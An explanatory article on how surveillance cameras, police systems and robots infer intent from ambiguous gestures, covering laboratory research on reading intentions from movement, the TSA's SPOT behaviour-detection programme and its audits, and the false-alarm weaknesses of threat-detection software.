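# Reading intent from ambiguous human gestures: how security cameras, police systems and robots handle harmless behaviour that looks like a threat

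## What does it mean for a machine to read intent from a gesture?

Gesture-based threat detection uses cameras and software to judge, from how people move or stand, whether someone is about to do harm. A gesture here is any visible movement or posture of the body, whether or not the person means to communicate by it. Intent is what the person plans to do next. Cameras can record gestures but not intent, so every such system has to infer intent from gestures.

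A person who raises both arms on a station platform may be greeting a friend, stretching after a long journey, surrendering to a police officer, calling for help or starting to attack someone. *Learning to understand others' actions*, a neuroscience paper on how the brain interprets what other people do, uses a similar example, in which a person raises a hand in the street to hail a taxi or swat a wasp and the context has to show which is more likely. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, think movement alone reveals more than this example suggests. In one of their experiments, volunteers extended the middle and ring fingers further when they reached for a bottle to pour from it than when they meant to move, throw or pass it. But the experiment measured one hand grasping one object in a laboratory, which is very different from observing someone raise both arms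 at the far end of a platform.

### Where such systems operate

In security screening, the operator of a station, school or stadium watches its own premises. An alert goes to staff, who can look at the picture, make an announcement, walk over or call the police.

In policing, the alert goes to an officer. *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), published by the German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org, reports that Berlin's police began permanent automated monitoring of Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction, in late October 2026. When the software rates a scene as relevant to the police, a monitor switches on in the control room, and the officer on duty can ignore it or send a patrol to check identity papers or search people.

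A robot or vehicle may stop, slow down, back away or carry on based on its own classification, without a person checking it first. In a mild example from *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the software of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot sorts people's upper-body gestures into six types, including neutral, aggressive and ambiguous, and selects the robot's movement in reply.

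### From pixels to action

Software makes five inferences to get from an image to a response. It works out the body's position from the pixels, names the gesture, interprets what the gesture means in that place, infers the person's intent, and chooses an action. Each step needs evidence that the previous one did not supply, and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

A program usually works out a person's body position from an image by estimating where the joints are and connecting them into a stick figure. The image must be sharp enough to show the limbs. If a pillar hides one of the woman's arms, the stick figure has only one raised arm, and the later steps analyse the wrong gesture. Old cameras, distance and glare cause similar errors. *Movens-Zero* (2026), a project that trains humanoid robots on videos of people, requires descriptions to state explicitly when a body part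 is cropped, hidden, blurry or off-screen, but an alert on a guard's screen may not include such a warning.

To name a gesture, a program needs to track positions over time, because in a single frame arms being raised look like arms being lowered. Programs therefore compare a sequence of positions with labelled examples, and they often smooth the result, because a single odd frame can set off an alarm. For example, the system in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) feeds joint positions to a classifier that looks for snatch-and-run thefts. It then reduces sporadic false positives with hysteresis, a filter that keeps the output from flickering on and off as scores waver. The label "raising clenched fists" describes what the video shows, whereas "threatening" includes a guess about the person's mind. Under the *Movens-Zero* rules,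 labellers should prefer the literal movement to any uncertain intention.

The meaning of a gesture depends on where it is made. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight described settings to make 4,800 test items. It asked five vision-language models (AI models that take images and text and answer in words) to name each gesture and choose what a safety system should do. In its answer key, an open palm means halt at once beside a moving crane or a working robot arm, calls for caution at a crosswalk with a stopped car, and requires no action in a living room. If the setting is unknown, the correct action is to verify. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right action only 53.3% of the time. When it was told which gesture the photograph showed, it still chose the right action only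 56.2% of the time. Always choosing the most frequent correct action for each gesture would have scored 62.5%.

So the model went wrong after it had recognised the gesture. The gap between recognising gestures and deciding how to respond is more reliable than the exact score, because the images are still photographs and a small group of academics settled the answers by consensus. The 4,800 items contain only 48 separate decisions, so the margin of error on GPT-4o's score runs from about 40% to 66%. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. Still, a high score for recognising gestures is no evidence that a system can decide what to do about them.

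Getting from a gesture's meaning to the person's intent requires facts such as what happened a minute earlier, who is standing in front of her, what she is shouting and whether a train has just pulled in. *IntentVLM* (2026), a paper on robots that work around people, defines intention recognition as inferring someone's committed plans by reasoning over their actions together with their beliefs, their goals and the limits of the situation. A camera records the actions and some of the situation, but not the beliefs or goals. *SPAN* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2025) nonetheless scores levels of "suspicious intention" in surveillance video by measuring how strongly the actions on screen are associated with a list of predefined suspicious concepts. A guard can see from the score how closely a scene resembles what researchers had in mind when they wrote the list.

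Testing this step is difficult because somebody has to know the true intent, so researchers usually hire actors. In *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (2026), each actor received one of ten messages to convey with the body alone, and that message became the label. Different models kept confusing the same messages. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the movements and in their flattening onto a two-dimensional image, rather than to a fault in any one model. Unlike passengers on a platform, these actors were trying to be understood.

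The last step is choosing an action, which requires some view of the harm a wrong response would do. A system could correctly infer that the woman is calling for help and still produce a bad result if its only response is to send officers who search her. Sometimes the best response is to abstain, which means withholding judgement and asking for more evidence or for a person to check. Kim and colleagues included an option to abstain, which was the correct answer for 1,200 of their items. Of the five models, only GPT-4o chose it about as often as it should have. One chose it 16 times in 4,800, and the other three never chose it.

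If each of the five inferences were right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, the chain would be right only 59% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and two sometimes cancel out. Phi-3.5-Vision, one of the models in *SafeGesture*, picked the correct action for 32.4% of items, but in about two fifths of those cases it had misidentified the gesture. An end-to-end success rate can therefore conceal that a system gets the right answer for the wrong reason and will fail in other situations.

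Many working systems go straight from a named gesture to an alert and leave meaning and intent to the reviewer, the person who looks at the alert before anyone acts. For example, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, wanted to detect aggression in a trial at one station. It could not, so it made "arms raised" the trigger instead, according to its *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*. A trigger is the visible event that a system reports. A trigger that substitutes for something the system cannot detect is a proxy.

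### The kinds of movement a camera picks up

Researchers use the term "emblems" for gestures that have a fixed meaning within a community and can replace words altogether. The thumbs-up is one, and so is raising both hands in surrender. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* gives the example of a baseball umpire crossing and extending the arms to signal that a runner is safe. Emblems are the easiest gestures to interpret for anyone who knows their meaning, but people outside the community can misread them.

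Other gestures accompany speech. Someone telling a friend how high the wave was may throw up both arms. The movement is hard to interpret without hearing the story, and station cameras often record no sound.

Much movement is unplanned. *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* summarises a common scheme for classifying gestures, in which touching, rubbing and scratching oneself are called adaptors. People mostly do these things without awareness or any wish to communicate, and stretching after a journey is unplanned in the same sense. Some adaptors last under three seconds and usually involve the face or head, while others continue as fidgeting. Some theories hold that adaptors help people manage stress, so anyone looking for nervous passengers may be tempted to treat them as evidence.

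Handling an object can also look like a threat. Reaching into a coat for a ticket resembles reaching for a knife, and lifting an umbrella overhead resembles lifting a club. Gesture research offers little help with this because it often excludes such movements before the analysis starts. The coders in *Gestures in Storytelling by Preschool Chinese-Speaking Children With and Without Autism*, for instance, excluded hand movements that manipulated an object, along with self-grooming. That makes sense for a study of communication, but a security camera has to deal with these movements.

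### Intent, emotion, deception and the act itself

When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of the raising if the upward movement is taken away. According to *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022), philosophers often credit that question with prompting the modern theory of action. A video of the gesture records only the upward movement, whatever the remainder is.

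The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention, and the woman on the platform may have all three at once. She raises her arms intentionally, rather than having someone jerk them upward. She raises them with the further intention of catching a friend's eye. She also has an intention for the future, to get on the next train. A system that tries to prevent violence needs to detect this last form, a plan not yet carried out, which is the least visible on camera.

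Emotion is also different from intent. A man who has just missed the last train may fling up his arms in anger and then sit down on a bench. Someone who has decided to hurt a stranger may look calm. Even a perfect anger detector would flag the first person but not the second.

Deception means creating a false impression, and people deceive for many reasons unrelated to violence, such as hiding that they have no ticket. Deception also makes movement a less reliable guide to intent, because a person can deliberately move in a way that looks harmless or alarming. Ansuini and colleagues cite an experiment on whether observers can tell a basketball player who is about to throw from one who is faking.

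Detecting an act already under way, such as a punch, requires no forecast, though a camera may confuse the punch with horseplay. In Mannheim, a German city whose police have used behaviour-detection software since 2018, the system distinguishes 15 categories of behaviour. According to Schwarzbeck's *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (2026), these include hitting, kicking, pushing and strangling, but also dancing, hugging and cycling, because the software has to tell harmless behaviour from violence. Berlin, he writes, has no such list. One possible trigger there is "loitering without reason", a phrase from the headline of heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin*, a report on the police plans. A camera can measure how long someone loiters, but a stick figure doesn't show whether the person has a reason, which is a question about intent.

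### Counting right and wrong alerts

Every judgement of this kind has one of four outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people raise both arms in front of a camera and 20 of them are about to attack someone.

| | About to attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 (hits) | 98 (false alarms) | 114 |
| No alert | 4 (misses) | 882 (correct silences) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

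Suppose a system watches 1,000 people on a platform, 20 of whom are real threats. The base rate, or the share of people watched who are real threats, is 2%. The system raises an alert for 16 of the 20 threats, which is a hit rate of 80%, and for 98 of the 980 harmless people, which is a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a real threat, is 16 of 114, or 14%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as catching four attackers in five, but about six alerts in seven would concern someone harmless. On a real platform, attackers are far rarer than one in fifty, so precision would be much lower.

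Published figures do not always use these denominators. Kim and colleagues report that one model, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised the gesture but wrongly called for intervention in 33.1% of items. They divide by all 4,800 items, but only 2,400 of those required no intervention. The model made this error on about two thirds of those 2,400.

Whether an alert is correct also depends on what it is meant to detect. Supervisors in the London trial could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. An alert about a passenger who set off the "arms raised" trigger by stretching would belong in the second category, since the software had correctly found raised arms. If the alert is meant to detect threats, it is a false alarm. So is an alert about a woman who raises her arms because she needs help, even though it could bring someone to help her.

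## Can intent be read from the way a person moves?

Anyone who builds a gesture-based threat detector assumes that people's movements reveal something about what they intend to do next. Psychologists have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments with bottles and cups, and with recordings from street cameras. The United States government applied a version of it to airline passengers, spending about $900 million by 2012.

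### Guessing the next action from a reach

The standard laboratory design changes a person's purpose but keeps the object and setting the same, so any difference in movement must come from the purpose. According to *The visible face of intention*, a review of this research, the design goes back to an experiment in which volunteers picked up a disc either to fit it carefully into place or to throw it. They slowed down for longer before grasping the disc when they meant to fit it.

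Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, whose group also worked on the bottle-grasping research described earlier, took the design further in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016). Seventeen seated volunteers reached for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Infrared cameras tracked 20 reflective markers on each volunteer's right hand, and the researchers calculated 16 measurements, such as wrist height, at ten points during the reach. A statistical classifier then sorted the reaches into drinking and pouring with 92.3% accuracy.

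The movement therefore does contain the information, and the same researchers tested whether people can see it. Observers watched video clips that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle, chose between "drink" and "pour", and rated their confidence. From these answers the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for telling the two kinds of reach apart perfectly. In the first experiment, 18 observers watched the 100 most typical reaches from half of the recordings and scored 0.61. When 17 other people watched all 256 reaches from that half, they scored 0.53, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. In a third experiment, the researchers used a model of how observers make their choices to select the 100 reaches it predicted would be easiest to read, and observers got 68% of those right.

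The better scores therefore come from selected reaches, but a station camera has to deal with whatever reaches people make. Some people may also be harder to read than others. *Doing It Your Way* grouped volunteers' movements by individual style and found that observers had more trouble judging intention from some styles.

Other laboratories have had mixed results with similar tasks. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, observers judged drinking and pouring correctly 73% to 74% of the time. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) used more lifelike scenes in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*. They filmed four actors picking up four different cups, with the whole upper body in view and a hat hiding the eyes, and asked observers whether the actor would drink from the cup or move it. Their first experiment found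 only weak evidence that people did better than chance. In a larger second experiment, whose plan they registered in advance, 49 observers were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers had not measured the movements with trackers, so they could not tell whether the clips lacked the information or the observers failed to use it.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions* (Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese, 2025), tested a social action. It showed 40 people clips of a hand reaching for a wooden block, either to put it down elsewhere or to pass it to a partner. The average AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Twenty people did clearly better than chance, 13 were close to guessing and seven were systematically wrong. Those seven had noticed a real difference between the movements but attached it to the wrong intention. Confidence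 had no significant effect on accuracy, so they could not have been identified by how sure they were. In a second group, who could also see the actor's face, nobody was systematically wrong, but the average was still 0.54.

Even this modest result may overstate how well people read intention. The clips of placing showed people alone, while the clips of passing showed people with a partner in front of them. The researchers' measurements suggest that people moved more slowly when a partner was present, whichever action followed, so observers may partly have been detecting the partner's presence.

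### Why a bottle differs from a crowd

The task in these experiments is easier than it would be in a railway station. The observers knew there were only two possible answers, each about equally common. On a platform, people reach into their coats for many reasons, and almost never for a knife. Within each experiment, the people in the clips also sat at a table and reached for the same kind of object. In a crowd, people move differently because they are old, cold, injured, late or carrying a heavy bag, and those differences can easily hide the few millimetres that distinguish one reach from another.

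Timing also matters. The volunteers drank or poured a moment after touching the bottle, so their purpose was already affecting how they moved their hands. Someone who plans to attack a train in an hour may walk through the ticket barrier like everyone else, because the plan requires nothing more at that point.

The volunteers also had no reason to hide what they were about to do. A competitive game is a little closer to a security setting. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, a classifier used a player's movements to predict which of three actions that player was about to choose. It was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, but it only had to choose among three known options.

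Cavallo and colleagues propose an account that fits these results, in which the observer uses the setting to work out a range of likely intentions before a movement starts, and details of the movement then help to select one. They have not shown that movement alone could reveal an intention the observer had not already considered.

### Predicting trouble from surveillance footage

Street camera recordings are a more realistic test because the people in them are not acting and the outcome is known. For *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues collected 100 scenes from cameras in British towns and cities. Eighteen led to fights or vandalism, 18 resembled those as closely as possible but led to no crime, and 64 showed various ordinary situations. Fifty members of the public and 50 professionals rated the scenes on a six-point scale.

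Observers could tell the scenes that led to crime from the ordinary ones and even from the lookalikes. Gestures and body position were particularly useful for predicting the outcome. This is the best evidence here that people can foresee violence from a camera picture. But it concerns trouble that was already developing in public, such as a quarrel turning into a fight, where the people involved were probably making little effort to hide their anger. Crime was also unusually common in the scenes, nearly one in five of which ended in it, whereas a control-room operator may have to cover dozens or hundreds of cameras, most of them showing nothing of interest.

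The professionals did no better than the public. Troscianko and colleagues were cautious about this result because most of the professionals were men, and a further experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task. If they are, the shortage of women among the professionals could have hidden a benefit from experience.

In *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (2011), the observers who made more accurate predictions were more aware of which people in a scene belonged together, which seemed to make them alert to breaches of normal conduct. For example, two men walking quickly towards a third look different if the observer has noticed that all three arrived together.

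Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, asked 33 students and 11 camera operators from Manchester City Council to push a joystick forward whenever a recording looked suspicious. The two groups gave similar ratings on average, but the operators agreed with one another more and tended to look at the same part of the screen at the same time. The study did not test whether the operators were right. Working in the same control room may have taught them to recognise danger, or it may have taught them the same habits of suspicion. The groups also differed in age and sex, so job experience may not explain the whole difference.

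### SPOT, the airport programme

Airport security poses a harder problem, because an attacker in a queue has good reason to look ordinary. In October 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, began testing the Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. It was partly inspired by the methods of El Al, Israel's airline. Early trials at New England airports tested whether the programme was practical to run, not whether it worked.

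National deployment began in fiscal year 2007. By fiscal year 2012 the agency had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million. *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the system worked. Officers received four days of classroom teaching and three days of on-the-job training. They memorised a list of behaviours and features of appearance that might indicate stress, fear or deception, and the points for each. Working in pairs, they watched the queue, sometimes chatted to passengers, and added up the points in their heads. They had about 30 seconds per passenger.

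If a passenger's score passed a threshold, the officers searched the person and their bags and asked more questions. If it passed a second, higher threshold, they called the police. Both officers had to agree that the passenger had passed the threshold, but they did not need to have seen the same signs.

TSA officials told GAO that they had designed the points system using professional judgement and the psychologist Paul Ekman's research on emotions and how people show them. After looking at the system, Ekman said it was unclear whether the points could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research to validate them. TSA replied that it had gone ahead because it needed to address threats that other security measures might miss. It added that nobody had rigorously validated any other large programme of this kind.

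The programme recorded what happened to the passengers its officers selected. For the later period, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) gives figures for 49 airports.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for extra screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of those selected | 0.7% | 0.6% |

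Of the 1,083 people arrested in the earlier period, 427 were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants and 166 had fraudulent documents. TSA found no direct link to terrorism in any of the cases involving warrants or documents, and programme officials did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. Attackers are so rare that almost any method of this kind will mostly stop harmless people, so the low arrest rate alone does not prove that the officers were guessing.

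GAO also found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports on at least 23 occasions. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because some of them may not have been nervous. Two, for example, were flying abroad, one to join militants in Somalia and the other to train in Pakistan, and neither was about to attack the airport. GAO suggested that TSA study checkpoint recordings of such people to see whether they had shown any of the listed signs. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), TSA concluded in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the picture quality was too poor to study behaviour.

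Officers did not apply the list uniformly. Lord (2013), the GAO director responsible for the audit, testified in *Aviation Security* that some officers selected nobody while others selected as many as 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor GAO examined. This could be because airports have different kinds of passengers, as TSA suggested, but TSA could not supply comparable data to check. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed at four airports, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently.

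### What the research on lying shows

SPOT depended on the idea that people with something to hide give themselves away. In 2013 GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that together combined the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. In those studies, people judging whether someone was lying were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If observers make mistakes equally often with liars and honest people, at that accuracy they would suspect about 54 of every 100 liars and 46 of every 100 honest people.

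Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact, which people usually associate with lying, had only weak links to deception. In one meta-analysis, people moved their hands, feet and legs less when they were lying, the opposite of what most people expect. In another, people with relevant training, such as police officers, were no better at spotting lies than people without it.

GAO found little research on whether behaviour reveals hostile plans, which is a separate question from whether it reveals lying. A 2008 study for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer future behaviour or intent. JASON also objected to counting the arrest of a drug smuggler as evidence that a method can find terrorists. A smuggler and a bomber may behave differently, and someone wanted for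 an unpaid fine may be more nervous than either.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA, objected that this research lacked "ecological and external validity", meaning its results might not carry over to an airport. The concern is fair for laboratory studies in which volunteers tell lies that matter little to them. GAO answered that the meta-analyses included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department also said GAO had ignored unpublished work supporting behaviour detection, although GAO had reviewed documents the department supplied, including a classified literature review.

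DHS also argued that SPOT did not try to identify liars or terrorists. It said officers looked for simple emotions such as fear or stress and sent passengers who showed them for closer screening. But TSA's strategic plan described the purpose as "finding individuals with the intent to do harm". If the programme only detects stress, it needs separate evidence that attackers are more visibly stressed than travellers who hate flying or are about to miss a connection.

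### The 2011 validation study

The strongest evidence for SPOT came from a study that DHS commissioned from a contractor and published in April 2011. One part examined records of 247,630 passengers whom officers had selected between 2006 and 2010, and found that 14 of 41 indicators were significantly more common among "high-risk" passengers. This category included people who had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. The other part compared 23,265 passengers selected through SPOT at 43 airports with 71,589 selected at random. Depending on the outcome measured, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger.

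Those differences are large, but GAO gave several reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair. Officers knew which passengers were in the random group, so they may have searched them less thoroughly. Passengers selected through SPOT also started the extra screening with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while the random group started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, and nobody could be arrested without that call. The SPOT group could therefore have had more arrests even if the two groups had been equally risky.

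The random selection also had problems. Managers at some airports excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check procedures, nine of them in the last two months. About 61% of the random group came from July to September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT group, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of travellers.

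GAO then repeated the analysis of the indicators with the full set of records. It found that 18 of the 41 indicators were positively associated with at least one high-risk outcome, and that 20 were negatively associated with at least one, meaning that passengers who showed those signs were less likely to have that outcome. The contractor had not reported any negative associations. DHS complained that GAO had used different statistical methods and reached misleading conclusions. GAO said that it had first reproduced the contractor's method and then extended it to more data.

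The records were too poor for either analysis to settle the matter. Officers learned to recognise 94 signs, but the database had room for only eight behaviours and six signs of deception per passenger. GAO concluded that these data could not show whether the indicators worked.

The same weakness affects the programme's evidence on hidden weapons. In March 2009 a senior DHS science official testified that people who showed certain indicators were more likely to be carrying prohibited items. That analysis used the SPOT database, in which GAO found totals that did not match. TSA also told GAO that people often carry prohibited items by mistake. A traveller who has forgotten about a penknife has no reason to look nervous, so finding the penknife does not show whether officers could recognise someone hiding a gun.

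### What became of the programme

GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence for the indicators. DHS disagreed, arguing that cutting one layer of security could weaken the others. TSA still reduced the funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open.

For *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO auditors checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. They rejected 137 because these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research but presented no original data. The other 20 were original research, but five did not meet accepted standards and 12 were not relevant to the indicators TSA cited them for. The remaining three sources supported eight indicators, seven of them with a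 single source each. The auditors found no valid evidence for the other 28 indicators.

The programme had shrunk by the time of this third audit. BuzzFeed put it at about 2,400 officers and $186 million in 2017. In a separate review of aviation security that year, GAO found that TSA had effectiveness data for passenger checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but still had none for behaviour detection.

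In its 2013 report, GAO did see some promise in other methods, citing studies in which interviewers asked unexpected questions and early research on machines that combine measurements of body movement, vocal stress and fleeting facial expressions. SPOT used none of these. At the time, researchers needed hours to code a few seconds of facial video. Software has since made this much faster, but SPOT's main problem was that its designers never showed that the signs on their list were linked to hostile intent. Software such as SPAN, which compares a scene with a list of suspicious concepts, needs the same evidence for its own list.

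GAO's objections suggest a better test, in which one team would select passengers and another would screen them without knowing why they had been chosen. The comparison group would be truly random, and the same rule for calling the police would apply to both groups. Even then, the researchers would almost certainly encounter no attackers and would have to use forged documents or actors as substitutes, whether they were testing officers or cameras.

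Intent is easier to predict from movement when the situation allows only a few outcomes. Research offers some support for predicting what two men squaring up outside a nightclub will do, and an observer there learns within seconds whether the prediction was right. There is very little support for predicting intent in an airport queue, where an officer has to guess at a plan that a passenger is hiding and may not carry out for hours, among hundreds of people who are anxious for ordinary reasons.

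## How does software turn a moving body into an alarm, and how well does it judge?

Like SPOT officers, who scored passengers against a memorised list, software that looks for threats has to turn what a person does into a decision about whether to raise an alarm. Designers mostly use one of four methods: they write a rule about the position of the body, train a classifier on examples of violence, train a program to pick out whatever is unusual, or give the video to a model that describes it in words. Each method has a step after which the data for a harmless movement and a hostile one can be identical.

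### Joint tracking and a rule

The simplest method uses the stick figure described earlier. A tracking program gives each person a number and follows them from frame to frame, and the designer writes a rule about the positions of their joints. A rule for raised arms might trigger an alert when both wrists have been higher than the shoulders in 20 of the last 25 frames, about a second of video. A rule for loitering might trigger an alert when a person has been in a marked area for ten minutes.

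The alert gives the time, the camera and the name of the rule, so staff can see why it went off. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* that stick figures also have the advantages of leaving out the details that identify a person and being less affected by changes of background or lighting.

But the details lost when the program replaces the picture with joint positions also matter for judging a threat. A woman waving to a friend, a man surrendering to a police officer and a man about to bring a bottle down on someone's head all satisfy the raised-arms rule, because the stick figure leaves out the friend, the officer and the bottle. Transport for London's "arms raised" trigger has the same limitation. A designer can add conditions, such as fast movement or another person within a metre, but each condition that removes false alarms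 also lets some attackers through.

If someone walks behind a pillar, the tracker may lose them and give them a new number when they reappear, which restarts the loitering rule's timer. A passenger waiting in full view for a late friend could therefore be more likely to set off the alert than a thief who keeps moving around.

### Training on labelled acts

To build a classifier, researchers collect video clips, label each one as violent or harmless, and train a neural network to match the labels. The network takes in the pixels or the joint positions and gives each clip a score *p* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a violent clip and 0 for a harmless one, the usual measure of error, called the loss, is:

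loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

A violent clip with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the total loss. In use, the system raises an alert whenever the score passes a threshold.

A classifier can take account of much more than a handwritten rule can, including speed, rhythm and how two people move in relation to each other, but it learns only the differences that its training examples contain. *Improving Video Violence Recognition with Human Interaction Learning* (2023) describes a network trained on the joints of people interacting. The network sometimes mistook harmless physical contact for fighting, but it was better than a conventional video-recognition network at telling violence from actions that closely resemble it. The alert depends only on the network's score, and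 a network trained without examples of hugs may give a hug and a struggle the same score.

### Looking for the unusual

Anomaly detection needs less labelling, because nobody has to mark the moment when something happened. Researchers often train these programs only on normal behaviour and treat any large departure from it as an anomaly. Sultani, Chen and Shah used a different approach in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018). Newer methods have overtaken theirs, but researchers still use their dataset, UCF-Crime. They gave each whole video a single label, normal or abnormal, and cut it into 32 segments. A network then gave every segment a score *f* between 0 and 1. Training compared an abnormal video *a* with a normal video *n* and reduced this loss:

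loss = max(0, 1 − max *f*(*aᵢ*) + max *f*(*nᵢ*)) + λ₁ Σ (*f*(*aᵢ*) − *f*(*aᵢ₊₁*))² + λ₂ Σ *f*(*aᵢ*)

*aᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the segments of the two videos, and λ₁ and λ₂ are small constants. The part before λ₁ compares the highest-scoring segment of each video. If the abnormal video's top score is 0.8 and the normal video's is 0.3, it equals 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. It reaches zero only when the abnormal video's top score is 1 and the normal video's is 0. The λ₁ part discourages sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments. The λ₂ part keeps most of the abnormal video's scores low, because a crime usually takes up only a short stretch of a recording.

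This loss rewards the network for giving a high score to any segment of the abnormal video. If the robbery videos happen to be darker than the normal ones, the network can reduce its loss by giving dark scenes high scores. Individual frames are also hard to interpret. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, note that a frame from UCF-Crime can show several overlapping activities, and that the crime sometimes happens off camera.

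An event can be abnormal without being hostile. The 13 kinds of abnormal event in UCF-Crime include fighting and robbery, but also road accidents, explosions and arrests. What counts as abnormal also depends on the place. Yao and colleagues note that running is normal in a park but may be suspicious in a restricted area. A man dancing alone on a platform and a man attacking someone may both get a high score because neither resembles the normal videos.

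Someone must still decide what score should raise an alarm. Yao and colleagues criticise much of the research for reporting only how well a program ranks abnormal clips above normal ones, which leaves operators without a sound basis for choosing that score.

### Describing the scene in words

The newest method combines an object detector with a vision-language model. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) describes a system in which a detector searches the video for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods. When it finds one with enough confidence, the system collects frames spanning about five seconds, from before, during and after the detection. A vision-language model checks a few of these frames and drops the case if it finds nothing suspicious. Otherwise it writes a report on what the people are doing, and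 a final step grades the threat as critical, high, medium or low and sends alerts.

Vision-language models are slow and expensive, which is one reason to run a detector before them. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated that having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 watch one camera all day would cost about $12,000. The fastest model they timed typically took 3.5 seconds to answer.

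In this design, the vision-language model never examines the scene if the detector misses the knife. If the detector mistakes an umbrella for an iron rod, only the model can correct the error. Mandal and colleagues' detector found 75.7% of the objects in its test images, and 85.7% of its detections were correct. The 1,588 test images contained 1,755 guns, knives and blunt objects, so these results give little idea of how often the detector would flag umbrellas on an ordinary platform. Mandal and colleagues did not test the threat grades, so there is no evidence that a "critical" alert means more danger than a "low" one.

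Some systems lose more information when they convert the scene into text. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model describes the video in up to 40 words, and a separate text classifier chooses the label that best follows from the description. If the description is "a man raises a metal rod", the classifier cannot tell whether he is attacking someone or passing the rod up to a colleague on a ladder.

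VESSI, a program by Cavasin and colleagues, takes one frame per second and asks a model a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows fighting. It uses neither a detector nor a long description, and an unclear answer does not raise an alert. They designed it to help investigators sort through recordings. The most reliable of the four models they tested flagged something in over 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. These figures measure how much work the program could save, but not how many of the flagged frames showed a crime.

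### Why missing lookalikes cause false alarms

All four methods tend to raise false alarms when their designers have many examples of threats but few of harmless acts that resemble them. Fights are rare on any one camera, so researchers have often used clips from ice hockey and films. *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) explains why these clips are poor training material for security systems. The hockey players look alike, their background hardly changes, and the camera pans and zooms, while most security cameras stay still.

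The researchers therefore built a new dataset from footage of cafés, bars, streets, buses and shops, mostly from YouTube. They took some of the harmless clips from existing surveillance datasets, so a network might partly learn to recognise where a clip came from instead of what the people in it were doing.

Suppose a training set contains 500 clips of fights and 500 of people standing or walking. Fast arm movement separates them perfectly, so the network can reduce its loss almost to zero without learning anything else about fights. On a platform, a woman waving both arms moves more like the fighters than like the people walking, so she gets a high fight score. Adding clips of people waving, hugging and playing would force the network to learn a better distinction. Researchers call such clips hard negatives, harmless examples chosen because they closely resemble a threat. Mannheim's categories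 for hugging and dancing serve a similar purpose.

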